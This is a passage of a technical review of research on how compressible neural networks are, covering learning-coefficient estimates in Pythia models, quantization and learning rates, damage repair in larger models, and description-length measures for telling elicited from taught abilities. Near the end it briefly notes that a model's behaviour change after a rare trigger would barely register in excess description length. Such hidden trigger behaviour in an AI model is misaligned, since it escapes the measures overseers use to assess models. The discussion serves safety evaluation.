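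Researchers draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which works like ordinary training except that each step also pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. They record the loss along the way. Urdshals and colleagues used a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, with $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$. They ran four chains of 200 steps for models with fewer than a billion weights and 100 steps for larger ones. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

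LLC estimates can be accurate for deep linear networks, where the true value is known. For most other networks, there is no known value to check them against. Even for networks with three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves only upper limits at the most degenerate points, where an earlier formula could be far from the known values. This is one reason for the Pythia experiment. Urdshals and colleagues argue that if the estimated LLC tracks compressibility, this is independent evidence that the estimates are meaningful.

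### The Pythia experiments

The Pythia models suit this purpose because they were all trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers released many checkpoints saved during training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable after that point.

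For each checkpoint, they moved any weight outside the range from $-m$ to $m$ to the nearest end, then rounded all the weights to evenly spaced values in that range, including zero. They searched for the $m$ that gave the lowest loss, so that a few very large weights would not stretch the grid. They then looked for the smallest grid size $n_q$ (one more than the number of allowed values) that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point. If the loss is in nats, a rise of 0.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 39%.

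Within each model, later checkpoints generally had a higher estimated LLC and needed a finer grid. Straight-line fits of the critical $n_q$ against the LLC had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. These fits leave out some checkpoints, and the paper gives no rule for deciding which to exclude. The linear relation therefore holds over part of training, as Urdshals and colleagues say, and the $R^2$ values do not measure how well the LLC predicts compressibility at a checkpoint chosen in advance. For the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, the rounding method failed altogether at step 90,000.

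The other ways of damaging or compressing the models gave less regular results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with $m$ set to the largest weight | Finer grids at higher LLC, but worse straight-line fits |
| Low-rank factorization of selected layers | Mostly less compressible at higher LLC, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated at higher LLC |
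| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too uneven to compare |

The factorization results provide little information about the smallest models, because the team did not factorize the embedding matrices, which contain most of those models' weights.

The result for equal noise is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because the volume law concerns ordinary distances in weight space and equal noise samples the neighbourhood of $w^*$ by those same distances. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training probably complicate the result. That is plausible, and it would also explain why noise that scales with the weights gives a cleaner result. But it would mean that the size of the weights strongly affects how much damage the network tolerates,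 separately from the LLC.

### How closely the results match the theory

The formula predicts that the number of bits per weight, $\log_2 n_q$, rises linearly with the LLC, which means that $n_q$ rises exponentially. The paper's introduction describes a linear relation with compressibility "measured in bits", but its results section and figure captions present a linear relation with $n_q$ itself as the formula's prediction. The fits may not be able to distinguish a linear from an exponential rise in $n_q$. When $n_q$ only doubles over the fitted range, a straight line fits a logarithmic curve with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The results are therefore compatible with the formula over a short range but do not confirm it.

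The predicted number of bits per weight is also far too small. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds, and the largest model has 6.9 billion weights. At a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ is 1, so an LLC of 690 would give one ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The coarsest grid the method allows has three values, $-m$, 0 and $m$, which take about 1.6 bits per weight.

Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic LLC values among the main problems with current practice. Better estimates alone would not close the gap, because the LLC can be at most $d/2$, which at this tolerance would give only half a bit per weight. The missing bits must come from something the formula leaves out, and the constant $c$ is an obvious candidate. Multiplying the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ by 100 leaves $\lambda$ at 1 but makes the good disc ten times narrower, so each weight needs 3.3 more bits at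 every tolerance. The term with $\lambda$ eventually outgrows these extra bits as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but it is still small at a tolerance of 0.5 and is zero at a tolerance of 1.

This weakens the paper's claim that degeneracy, rather than curvature, makes the leading contribution to compressibility. The claim holds in the limit of very small tolerances, but at a tolerance of 0.5 curvature may well matter more. A fairer test would vary the tolerance, since going from 0.5 to 0.25 should double the slope of the line between the LLC and the number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues tried three tolerances and report that the curves kept their general shape, but they did not compare the slopes with this prediction.

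### What the sampler measures

The estimation formula gives another reason for doubt. With $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model. If this is the usual loss per token in nats, an estimate of 270 means a rise of 9 nats, enough to make a good language model, with a loss of about 2 nats, roughly as bad as random guessing. If the average rise stayed within the tolerance of 0.5, the estimate would be at most 15. The sampler therefore seems to reach weight settings far outside the region whose volume the theory describes.

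Ji and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples towards the trained weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the pull determined where the samples went, and the loss had almost no influence.

They therefore replaced the sampler with direct measurements, one component at a time, for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. As a test task they used nested brackets, where the model must predict the right closing bracket. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, curvature alone accounted for the average rise in loss to within 0.04%. In a valley that curvature describes fully, the estimate for a component becomes

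$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, $r$ is the typical distance the samples may move, and $\tau$ plays the part of $n\beta$. A steep direction contributes almost 1/2 and a shallow one almost nothing. Raising $\tau r^2$ moves the dividing line, so that shallower directions also count.

Ji and colleagues found that the LLC estimate grew roughly as the 0.6th power of $\tau r^2$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$, or about sixteenfold. If a component had a clear gap between its few steep directions and its many flat ones, the estimate would level off once it included all the steep ones. The theory remains valid in the limit, but there is no single value for the LLC over this range, so a practical estimate measures how many directions matter at a chosen resolution.

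Urdshals and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on $\beta$, and that the one theoretically justified value makes sampling unstable for these models. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings, and assume that this dependence does not distort the comparison. They also note that the sampler's mathematical guarantees require long chains and shrinking steps, and that some of the other conditions do not hold for all neural networks.

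An estimate from distant samples may still carry information. In Ji and colleagues' data, it correlated at 0.50 with how much faster the loss rises than curvature predicts, after they adjusted for curvature and other factors. This excess followed a trend shared by most of the model and did not distinguish the components that mattered for the task. They mostly measured single components, though they also studied pairs and one group of eight attention heads. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and it did not test compression. Still, its results make it doubtful that the estimates for whole Pythia models count degenerate directions near the trained weights.

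### Separating the LLC from curvature and training time

The curvature of the loss directly affects how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded. If the rounding errors are small and independent, rounding to a grid with spacing $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of all the curvatures. A model with four times the total curvature therefore needs a grid twice as fine for the same increase in loss, whatever its LLC. This approximation may break down before the loss has risen by 0.5, but total curvature is an obvious alternative to the LLC as a predictor of compressibility, and the Pythia study does not include it.

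Training time could also explain the correlation between the LLC and the critical $n_q$. The LLC rises smoothly with training step in all but the three smallest models, and Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the critical $n_q$ against training step gives similar curves. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would then correlate strongly with $n_q$, whether or not it was related to complexity. The cause could even be a feature of the training schedule, such as the decay of the learning rate. The models with 14, 31 and 70 million weights offer a better test, because their LLC does not rise smoothly with training step. The straight-line fits are good for these models too, but only over selected ranges of checkpoints.

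Ji and colleagues show how much a shared trend can affect a correlation. They compared the total curvature of each component with the effect of removing that component, across 148 checkpoints. The median correlation was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 once they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. When they compared only the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, with the same adjustments, the correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own removal effect with the median effect across all components.

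The same comparison would be a much stricter test of the Pythia results. If the LLC measures what limits compression, $n_q$ should increase by an unusually large amount at checkpoints where the LLC jumps, after adjusting for training step and curvature. An $R^2$ of 0.98 between two steadily rising curves cannot show this.

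## Why language models grow harder to compress with training and size

The Pythia models needed finer grids as training went on, and two studies from 2024 had already fitted formulas to this pattern. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. For a model with $N$ weights, $D$ training tokens and $P$ bits per weight after quantization, the two teams' fits for the increase in loss are

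$$\delta \propto \frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta \approx 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.53}}{N^{0.23}\,P^{5.5}} .$$

The formulas look different but give similar predictions:

| Change | Kumar and colleagues: increase in loss multiplied by | Ouyang and colleagues: increase in loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the training data | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Twice the weights | 0.79 | 0.85 |
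| 3 bits per weight instead of 4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

At low precision, the damage from quantization can eventually outgrow the benefit of further training. Kumar and colleagues found that when small models had already been trained on a great deal of data, training them on more tokens made their quantized versions worse. Ouyang and colleagues used their formula to predict that 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a model with 70 billion weights by 0.2 nats after about 17 trillion training tokens.

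Kumar and colleagues offer the intuition that a model packs more information into its weights as it sees more data, so the same rounding destroys more of it. Quantization error would then roughly measure how much a model has learned, and Ouyang and colleagues propose using it to judge whether a model is fully trained. They also observe that weights barely change between late checkpoints, and suggest that rounding then pushes them outside their recent range. But as training goes on, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and that alone would make the weights change less.

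### Separating the data from the learning rate

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that the falling learning rate accounts for most of the pattern. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls smoothly from early in training until the end, so a later checkpoint has been trained on more data and also has a lower learning rate. Some newer models keep the learning rate constant for most of training, so that only the amount of data changes, and then lower it quickly at the end.

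The team quantized checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that also appears in both earlier studies. GPTQ rounds each layer's weights so as to change the layer's outputs on some sample text as little as possible. If $L$ is the loss on held-out web text before quantization and $L_q$ the loss afterwards, the quantization error is

$$\frac{L_q}{L} - 1 .$$

A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 is therefore an error of 5%. Dividing by $L$ makes the same absolute rise in loss look larger as the model improves, but this effect is far too small to explain the jumps the team found. If the loss falls by 5%, the measured error grows by about a twentieth of its value.

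SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The error from quantizing it to 4 bits rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed nearly flat. When the learning rate fell over the last part of training, the error rose far above any earlier value. Average accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed a similar but noisier pattern under 3-bit quantization.

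The OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, were trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens with a cosine learning-rate schedule, followed by a short phase in which the learning rate decayed steeply. Their 3-bit error grew gradually in the first phase and sharply in the second. The developers also switched to higher-quality data for the second phase, so these runs alone cannot show which change mattered. Two other open models were less regular: Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, and Amber's error jumped at one point for no known reason. In both, the error also rose as the learning rate fell.

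SmolLM3's later training is also evidence against the idea that fragile information accumulates steadily. The model saw more data at every stage, but its quantization error fell with training on longer texts, rose a lot in a stage meant to teach general reasoning, and fell again with fine-tuning and preference training.

For a cleaner test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero. The finished models had similar quantization errors, although the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest. Kumar's formula would predict almost three times the damage for that difference in data.

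The amount of data may still have some effect. The error rose slightly during the constant phase, and in a model with 70 million weights it kept growing with the number of tokens even under the newer schedule, though more slowly than under the cosine one. Kumar and colleagues also tried a linear schedule on their smallest model and still found growth. But a linear schedule also lowers the learning rate throughout training, so their check could not separate the effect of more data from that of a falling learning rate.

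### Choosing a model that rounds well

Developers may be able to influence how well their models quantize through the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the 160-million-weight run with different peak learning rates, and higher rates consistently gave lower quantization error. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 led to about the same loss before quantization, but the model trained at 0.003 had lower loss after it. In a larger test on the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 architecture, with 300 billion tokens, higher rates again gave lower error, and the errors were smaller. Stronger weight decay also helped, though less than a higher learning rate.

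Another option is to average the weights of several checkpoints, which smooths out the noise of training much as lowering the learning rate does. The team averaged the last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, from a run with a constant learning rate. Before quantization, the average was better than the individual checkpoints but worse than models whose learning rate had fallen to zero. At 3 bits, it matched or beat the latter. The final versions of the larger OLMo2 models are averages of several runs, and they also had lower error than any of those runs.

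The information account could still hold if SmolLM3 learned more while its learning rate fell, and its loss did drop in that period. Lower learning rates may let a model store finer details that larger updates would overwrite. This is plausible and would explain the timing of the jump, but it explains the comparison between peak learning rates less easily, because two models trained on the same data to similar losses quantized differently. The two models could hold different amounts of information, but then neither the number of training tokens nor the loss would show how much, and quantization error could not be used as evidence of it without a separate measurement.

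### Sharper valleys at lower learning rates

Curvature offers a more direct explanation. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac12 s x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom of the valley and $s$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta s)x$. If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step lands further from the bottom than the last, so training cannot settle in a valley that sharp. Halving the learning rate doubles the largest curvature at which training can settle.

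Networks often move towards this limit. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe earlier work in which curvature in the steepest direction rose to about $2/\eta$ during training and then hovered there. They caution that nobody has definitively shown this for language models, which train on random batches with optimisers that adapt to curvature. Several studies have found, however, that language models enter sharper regions when the learning rate falls. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why models with long pretraining lose more of their general abilities during fine-tuning, which, like compression, disturbs trained weights.

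Measurements in the 160-million-weight model agree with this account. The sum of all the curvatures determines how much small, independent rounding errors raise the loss. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, and the quantization error followed much the same pattern. The sum was smaller in models trained with higher peak learning rates. Quantization moved these models' weights further from their original values but raised the loss less, because the loss surface was flatter.

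Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the link between curvature and quantization error as a hypothesis. In another experiment, they changed the optimiser in a way that reduced the late growth of the gradients and altered the overall size of the weights. The quantization error hardly changed, which makes gradient growth and weight size less likely explanations.

### What the Pythia correlation can still show

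Pythia's developers used a cosine learning-rate schedule, so within each run the learning rate falls as the number of training tokens rises. The estimated LLC and the grid size that Urdshals and colleagues measured also rise during the run. The correlation between them suggests that the LLC estimate follows a real property of the trained weights, which is how precisely one must store them. A correlation in the opposite direction would have counted against the theory. But the observed correlation cannot show that this property is the complexity of what the model learned from its data, because the learning rate can change how well a model quantizes while the data stay the same.

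Loss geometry could explain both findings, though perhaps through curvature rather than the degeneracy that the theory emphasises. In Ji and colleagues' formula for the LLC estimate, a shallow direction for which the product $\tau r^2\mu$ is 0.1 contributes about 0.045. If its curvature becomes four times as large, it contributes about 0.14, and rounding along it raises the loss four times as much, but the exact learning coefficient stays the same. A falling learning rate could therefore raise both the estimated LLC and the required grid size by increasing curvature, without changing the degeneracy. This prediction is untested, and the sampler in the Pythia study may have strayed too far from the trained weights for local curvature to determine the estimates.

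The branched runs would make a good control. At each branching point, a researcher could measure the LLC, the grid size at a fixed loss tolerance and the sum of the curvatures, both before and after the learning rate falls. The constant phase shows the effect of more data at a fixed learning rate, and each branch shows mainly the effect of lowering it. Three results would be especially informative:

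- If the LLC climbs through the constant phase while the grid size stays flat, the schedule probably produced much of the correlation in Pythia.
- If both jump when the learning rate falls, and the rise in curvature predicts the new grid size, the LLC adds nothing to curvature as an explanation.
- If the LLC predicts differences in grid size between models with the same total curvature and the same schedule, it measures something relevant that curvature misses.

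The first of these comparisons needs no new training, since SmolLM3's intermediate checkpoints are available. One could change curvature without changing the schedule by penalising sharpness during training, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) does with small OLMo models. Another test would keep the schedule fixed and vary how much there is to learn, for instance by adding random strings of known length to the training data for the model to memorise. If compressibility measures learned information, models with more to memorise should need more bits.

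### Damage and repair in larger models

Both formulas predict that, with the same data, larger models lose less from quantization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, report what looks like the opposite. They study a single skill in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the library, and Ben lent a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. The team measured performance as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

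They switched off the strongest retrieval heads and added up the contribution that these heads had made to the difference. Call this the damage $D_h$. The final difference often fell by less, because the rest of the network compensated. The harm that reaches the output is

$$H = D_h - R - B - N .$$

$R$ comes from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat. When retrieval weakens, they lower it by less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers. $N$, the effect of the rescaling before the output, is usually small.

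Switching off the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others, so the team adjusted the intervention until the damage was about 0.8 logits in each. On 2,000 new sentences, they found:

| Weights | Damage | Offset by weaker suppression | Offset by other attention heads | Harm at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
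| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, but more than half of it remained in the three larger ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first raise the score of the right name too far and then use suppression to correct it, while larger models get the score right more directly and so have less suppression to release when retrieval fails. In undamaged runs, suppression lowered the difference by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

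This mechanism fits the smallest model well but does not explain the next two. In the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion weights, weaker suppression offset none of the damage, and other attention heads made up for it. Why those heads help less in larger models is still unknown. They do still respond, because holding the most helpful ones at their normal output in the largest model increased the harm by 0.30 logits. The team raises the possibility that opposing responses from many heads partly cancel. Each of the six models also comes from a single training run, so the sharp change between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights may be partly due to chance.

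Compression showed the same pattern less clearly. The team rounded only the retrieval heads to 4 bits and measured how much of the damage reached the output. In Pythia, this share rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, an older family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million weights to 98% at 6.7 billion. When the team instead removed half of the heads, repair declined with size only if they deliberately chose patterns that included many of the strongest retrieval heads. Random patterns produced no steady trend.

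### Whether larger models are more compressible

These results are compatible with larger models losing less overall. Gupta and colleagues held the damage roughly constant and measured how much of it reached the output, while ordinary quantization damages different models by different amounts. If 4-bit rounding did 0.5 logits of damage to a small model's retrieval heads and only 0.1 to a large model's, the large model would lose less at the output, about 0.09 logits against 0.28, even though it repaired a smaller share of the damage. The damage varied in their own data too. They aimed for 0.5 logits when rounding the heads, but did not reach it in the model with 2.8 billion weights, even with 170 heads quantized. The paper's subtitle says that compression hurts more as language models scale, which is broader than an experiment on one skill can support.

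The claim from generalisation bounds that larger models compress better is about yet another quantity, the average loss over a large body of text. A language model can lose a skill that few tokens depend on and still have a good average, and the bounds would barely change. The retrieval experiments are therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a compressed model has kept a particular ability.

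Even for average loss, "more compressible" can mean fewer bits per weight or a smaller total size. With the data held fixed, the formula from Ouyang and colleagues implies that a model ten times larger can use about 9% fewer bits per weight for the same increase in loss, but its compressed file is still about nine times as large. Description length measures total size, so by that measure the larger model is harder to compress.

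If the data also grow tenfold, as the Chinchilla recommendation implies, the same formula predicts twice the loss from quantization, and Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts about 1.5 times as much. Larger models would then need more bits per weight, but the two largest terms in the bounds shrink only if larger models need fewer. However, Finzi and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization did less harm to larger models among Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. This disagreement may come from the quantization method, or from fitting one formula to 2, 3 and 4 bits at once. The learning rate cannot easily explain it, because Ouyang's formula comes from the same training runs.

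## Counting the bits a model absorbs as it learns

The precision that a model's weights need depends partly on the learning rate, so it is an unreliable measure of how much the model learned from its data. With a prequential code, we can count bits without inspecting the weights.

### Sending a network without its weights

In this code, a sender and a receiver train identical networks, and the sender encodes each new batch using the network trained on the earlier batches. For labelled photographs, the receiver already has the images, so the message contains only the labels. After the last batch, the receiver can finish training and obtain the sender's network.

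In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues credit Blier and Ollivier (2018) with showing that this code works well on deep networks. Blier and Ollivier argued that the total length must include a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with it. But the message encodes only labels, with no separate part for the weights. To isolate the network's share of the total, one can subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels if the trained network had been available from the start.

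There are two ways to do this. Let $\ell_i$ be the cost of label $i$ when it arrives, $L_{\text{train}}$ the finished network's average loss on the $n$ training labels, and $L_{\text{new}}$ its average loss on new examples from the same source. Yang and colleagues use the regret, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the excess description length (EDL):

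$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n L_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n L_{\text{new}} .$$

Suppose four labels take 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 bits to encode as they arrive, 2.4 bits in total. The finished network has a loss of 0.05 bits per training label and 0.2 bits per new one. The regret is $2.4 - 4 \times 0.05 = 2.2$ bits, and the EDL is $2.4 - 4 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ bits. They differ by 0.6 bits, which is the generalisation gap of 0.15 bits per label times the four labels. Regret measures all the information the network absorbed from its training labels, and EDL measures the part of it that helps on new data.

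Regret and EDL differ most when a network memorises random labels. Take 1,000 coin flips as labels. If the network assigns each label a probability of one half on the first pass through the data, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. Further passes let it memorise them all, which brings the training loss close to zero and the regret close to 1,000 bits. Encoding new labels still takes at least one bit each on average, so the EDL is at most zero. If the network has become overconfident and gives 90% to one answer on every new example, it is right half the time, its average loss is about 1.74 bits, and the EDL is about −740 bits. Donoway and colleagues state in a proposition that the expected EDL for random labels is exactly zero, but this holds only if the network still assigns new labels a probability of one half. They acknowledge elsewhere that training far past the best stopping point can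 make EDL negative.

The two teams also measure the code length differently. Yang and colleagues train for 40 to 200 passes on all the labels received so far before encoding the next block. Donoway and colleagues add up the losses from only the first pass. The same data and architecture can therefore have different code lengths under the two methods, and both lengths depend on the optimiser and learning rate.

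### What regret says about the weights

Blier and Ollivier's argument left open which description of the network the code contains. Yang and colleagues answer this with a specific code for the weights. Keep the training inputs $X$ fixed, draw their labels afresh from the true distribution $P$, and train. Weights that often result from this procedure get short codewords, and weights that rarely result from it get long ones. If training involves no randomness of its own, the theorem is

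$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; H(\theta \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\bigr] .$$

The entropy $H(\theta\mid X)$ is the average codeword length for the trained weights $\theta$. The second term is the number of bits wasted because the network's running predictions, $Q$, differ from the true label probabilities. When training involves random choices, such as batch order, the theorem subtracts the bits that only record those choices.

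The proof compares the trained network with an observer who knows the weights, the inputs, the training procedure and $P$, but not the labels. It assumes that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as this observer could, which nobody can check directly for a real network. The assumption fails if the network underfits. It also fails under strong memorisation, because the observer can then almost infer the labels from the weights. This second failure matters less, because even without the assumption, the whole prequential code, before subtracting the final training loss, is on average at least as long as the description of the weights. The regret can therefore fall short of that description's length by at most the final training loss, which is tiny for a network that has memorised everything.

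A bigger problem is that the code for the weights assumes the true relation between inputs and labels is known. If each photograph has one correct label, redrawing the labels always gives the same ones, and training without randomness always gives the same weights, so their codeword has length zero, however intricate they are. The theorem then shows only that the regret is at least the number of bits wasted on poor predictions. For random labels, the same code can assign the weights up to 166,000 bits on CIFAR10, so it separates rules from noise, but only by assuming the rule is already known. It does not measure how many bits someone without that knowledge would need to write down the network.

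Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee on test error from the regret. It applies to a fixed pool of examples split at random into training and test sets. The code in the proof must state which examples went into the training set, and this cancels any evidence that the split could provide. With four training examples and two test examples, there are 15 possible splits. If a labelling is wrong on exactly two of the six examples, both errors fall in the test set with probability 1/15. Even at zero regret, the guarantee rules out only outcomes with a probability below $\delta/30$, so it cannot rule out a test set on which every answer is wrong. The same calculation works for sets of any size, and the version for randomised training has the same flaw. The guarantee is therefore always vacuous, so the case for regret rests on the experiments.

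### Regret and the generalisation gap in image classifiers

For CIFAR10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks, each on 15,000 images divided into up to 40 blocks. They coded the first block by uniform guessing and made the later blocks progressively larger. The correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or classification error. On the same configurations, an earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for classification error. A combined measure, which also counts how much the network's internal activity reveals about its input, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72.

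On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations were again above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on all 50,000 images. Three of these networks had negative regret, so their regret could not be an upper limit on any description length. All three were small, with very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%.

The 540 CIFAR-10 networks cover only 27 configurations: three depths of one architecture, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. The networks repeat each configuration with different seeds and different samples of images. The correlations exclude runs with a training accuracy of 85% or less. The CIFAR-100 runs varied the depth, the weight decay and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random), one at a time. Within each collection, the size of the training set stayed the same. All the networks were convolutional ResNets that learned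 from the true labels, so the experiments do not test whether regret separates learning from memorising. Training on random labels would have tested this directly.

The high correlation is also partly built in. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{n} = \frac{\text{EDL}}{n} + \text{generalisation gap} .$$

The gap that regret is meant to predict is thus one of regret's two parts. If the other part, EDL per example, differs little between runs, regret will correlate almost perfectly with the gap, however long the networks' descriptions are.

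Yang and colleagues say an advantage of regret is that it needs no held-out data. But in this code the network predicts each block before training on it, so every block first serves as a test set. On CIFAR10, networks that had trained on more than 40% of the images predicted the second half of the labels. The regret is therefore close to an ordinary generalisation gap for slightly less trained networks. A fairer comparison would be to set aside the last tenth of the images, measure the gap on those, and check whether the full regret predicts the final gap any better than that measurement does. Not subtracting the training loss from either side would remove another source of shared variation.

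### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

EDL explicitly depends on held-out data, so Yang and colleagues object to it as a measure of a model's complexity. But Donoway, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her three co-authors at the AI company Anthropic use it for a different purpose. They want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has ("elicitation") or gives it a new one ("teaching"). The two cases can look the same before fine-tuning, because a model may fail a test either because it lacks the skill or because nothing prompts it to use the skill. The distinction matters because if a handful of examples can bring out a dangerous ability, people with few resources can do it.

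EDL is provably non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Each label then takes, on average, at least as many bits to encode when it arrives as a new label takes at the end of training, so every term in the sum is non-negative. Large learning rates and long training on little data can each violate this condition. EDL per example also provably approaches an older measure, surplus description length, if the model approaches the best loss its architecture allows. Surplus description length subtracts this best possible loss, which is usually unknown, while EDL subtracts a measurable loss.

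The third result links EDL to how much the model improved. If $L_0$ is the loss on new data before training and $\bar L$ is its average over the training steps, then on average

$$L_0 - L_{\text{new}} = (L_0 - \bar L) + \frac{\text{EDL}}{n} .$$

In the example with four labels, the loss fell from 1.0 to 0.2. This improvement of 0.8 bits is the sum of $L_0 - \bar L$ and the EDL per example, which are 0.4 bits each. Donoway and colleagues assume that $L_0 - \bar L$ is not negative, so EDL per example is a lower bound on the total improvement, although they describe it as an upper bound. A model can improve enormously with very little EDL, as their account of elicitation requires.

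### How a few bits can change a lot

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain what EDL does and does not count. One concerns how much a single example can reveal. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question, while the rest give "no". The learner therefore assigns "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. A "yes" takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the correct rule. Usually the answer is "no", which takes almost no bits to encode and eliminates one rule.

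A yes/no label provides at most one bit on average, and in this case it provides about 0.01 bits. The mutual information between a label and a rule is an average of this kind and cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it can be large even when the label's own entropy is small. The mistake matters little for language models, whose training answers are often whole sentences and can carry many bits. It also doesn't undermine the point about elicitation. For a pretrained model that can already do sums, the only uncertainty may be whether "What is 2 + 2?" calls for a number or a remark about arithmetic, and one example can resolve that.

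Another toy model covers rules that apply to rare inputs. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs adds about 0.01 bits per example to the average improvement. A change in how a model behaves after a rare trigger would therefore have little effect on EDL, even if that behaviour were the most dangerous thing about the model.

A task may also require many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 50 and each example covers one at random, seeing all of them takes about 225 examples on average. Until then, the model keeps failing on the missing pieces, and each further example becomes more useful as the set nears completion. Learning the answer format has the opposite effect, because a model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", which produces a burst of EDL unrelated to the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

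These models lead to the proposed signs for distinguishing elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL is small relative to the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, and total EDL is large. A simplified case shows why. For an elicited ability, the first label takes 2 bits to encode and each later one takes 0.1. For a taught ability, each label takes 2 bits until the model has seen 1,000 examples, and 0.1 after that.

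| Training examples | Elicited: total EDL | Elicited: EDL per example | Taught: total EDL | Taught: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.9 bits | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 bits | 0.0019 | 1,900 bits | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 bits | 0.00019 | 1,900 bits | 0.19 |

Both abilities end at the same loss, but the taught one took a thousand times as many bits. The table also shows that the first sign would not distinguish them in a study that used only large datasets, because EDL per example falls for both beyond 1,000 examples.

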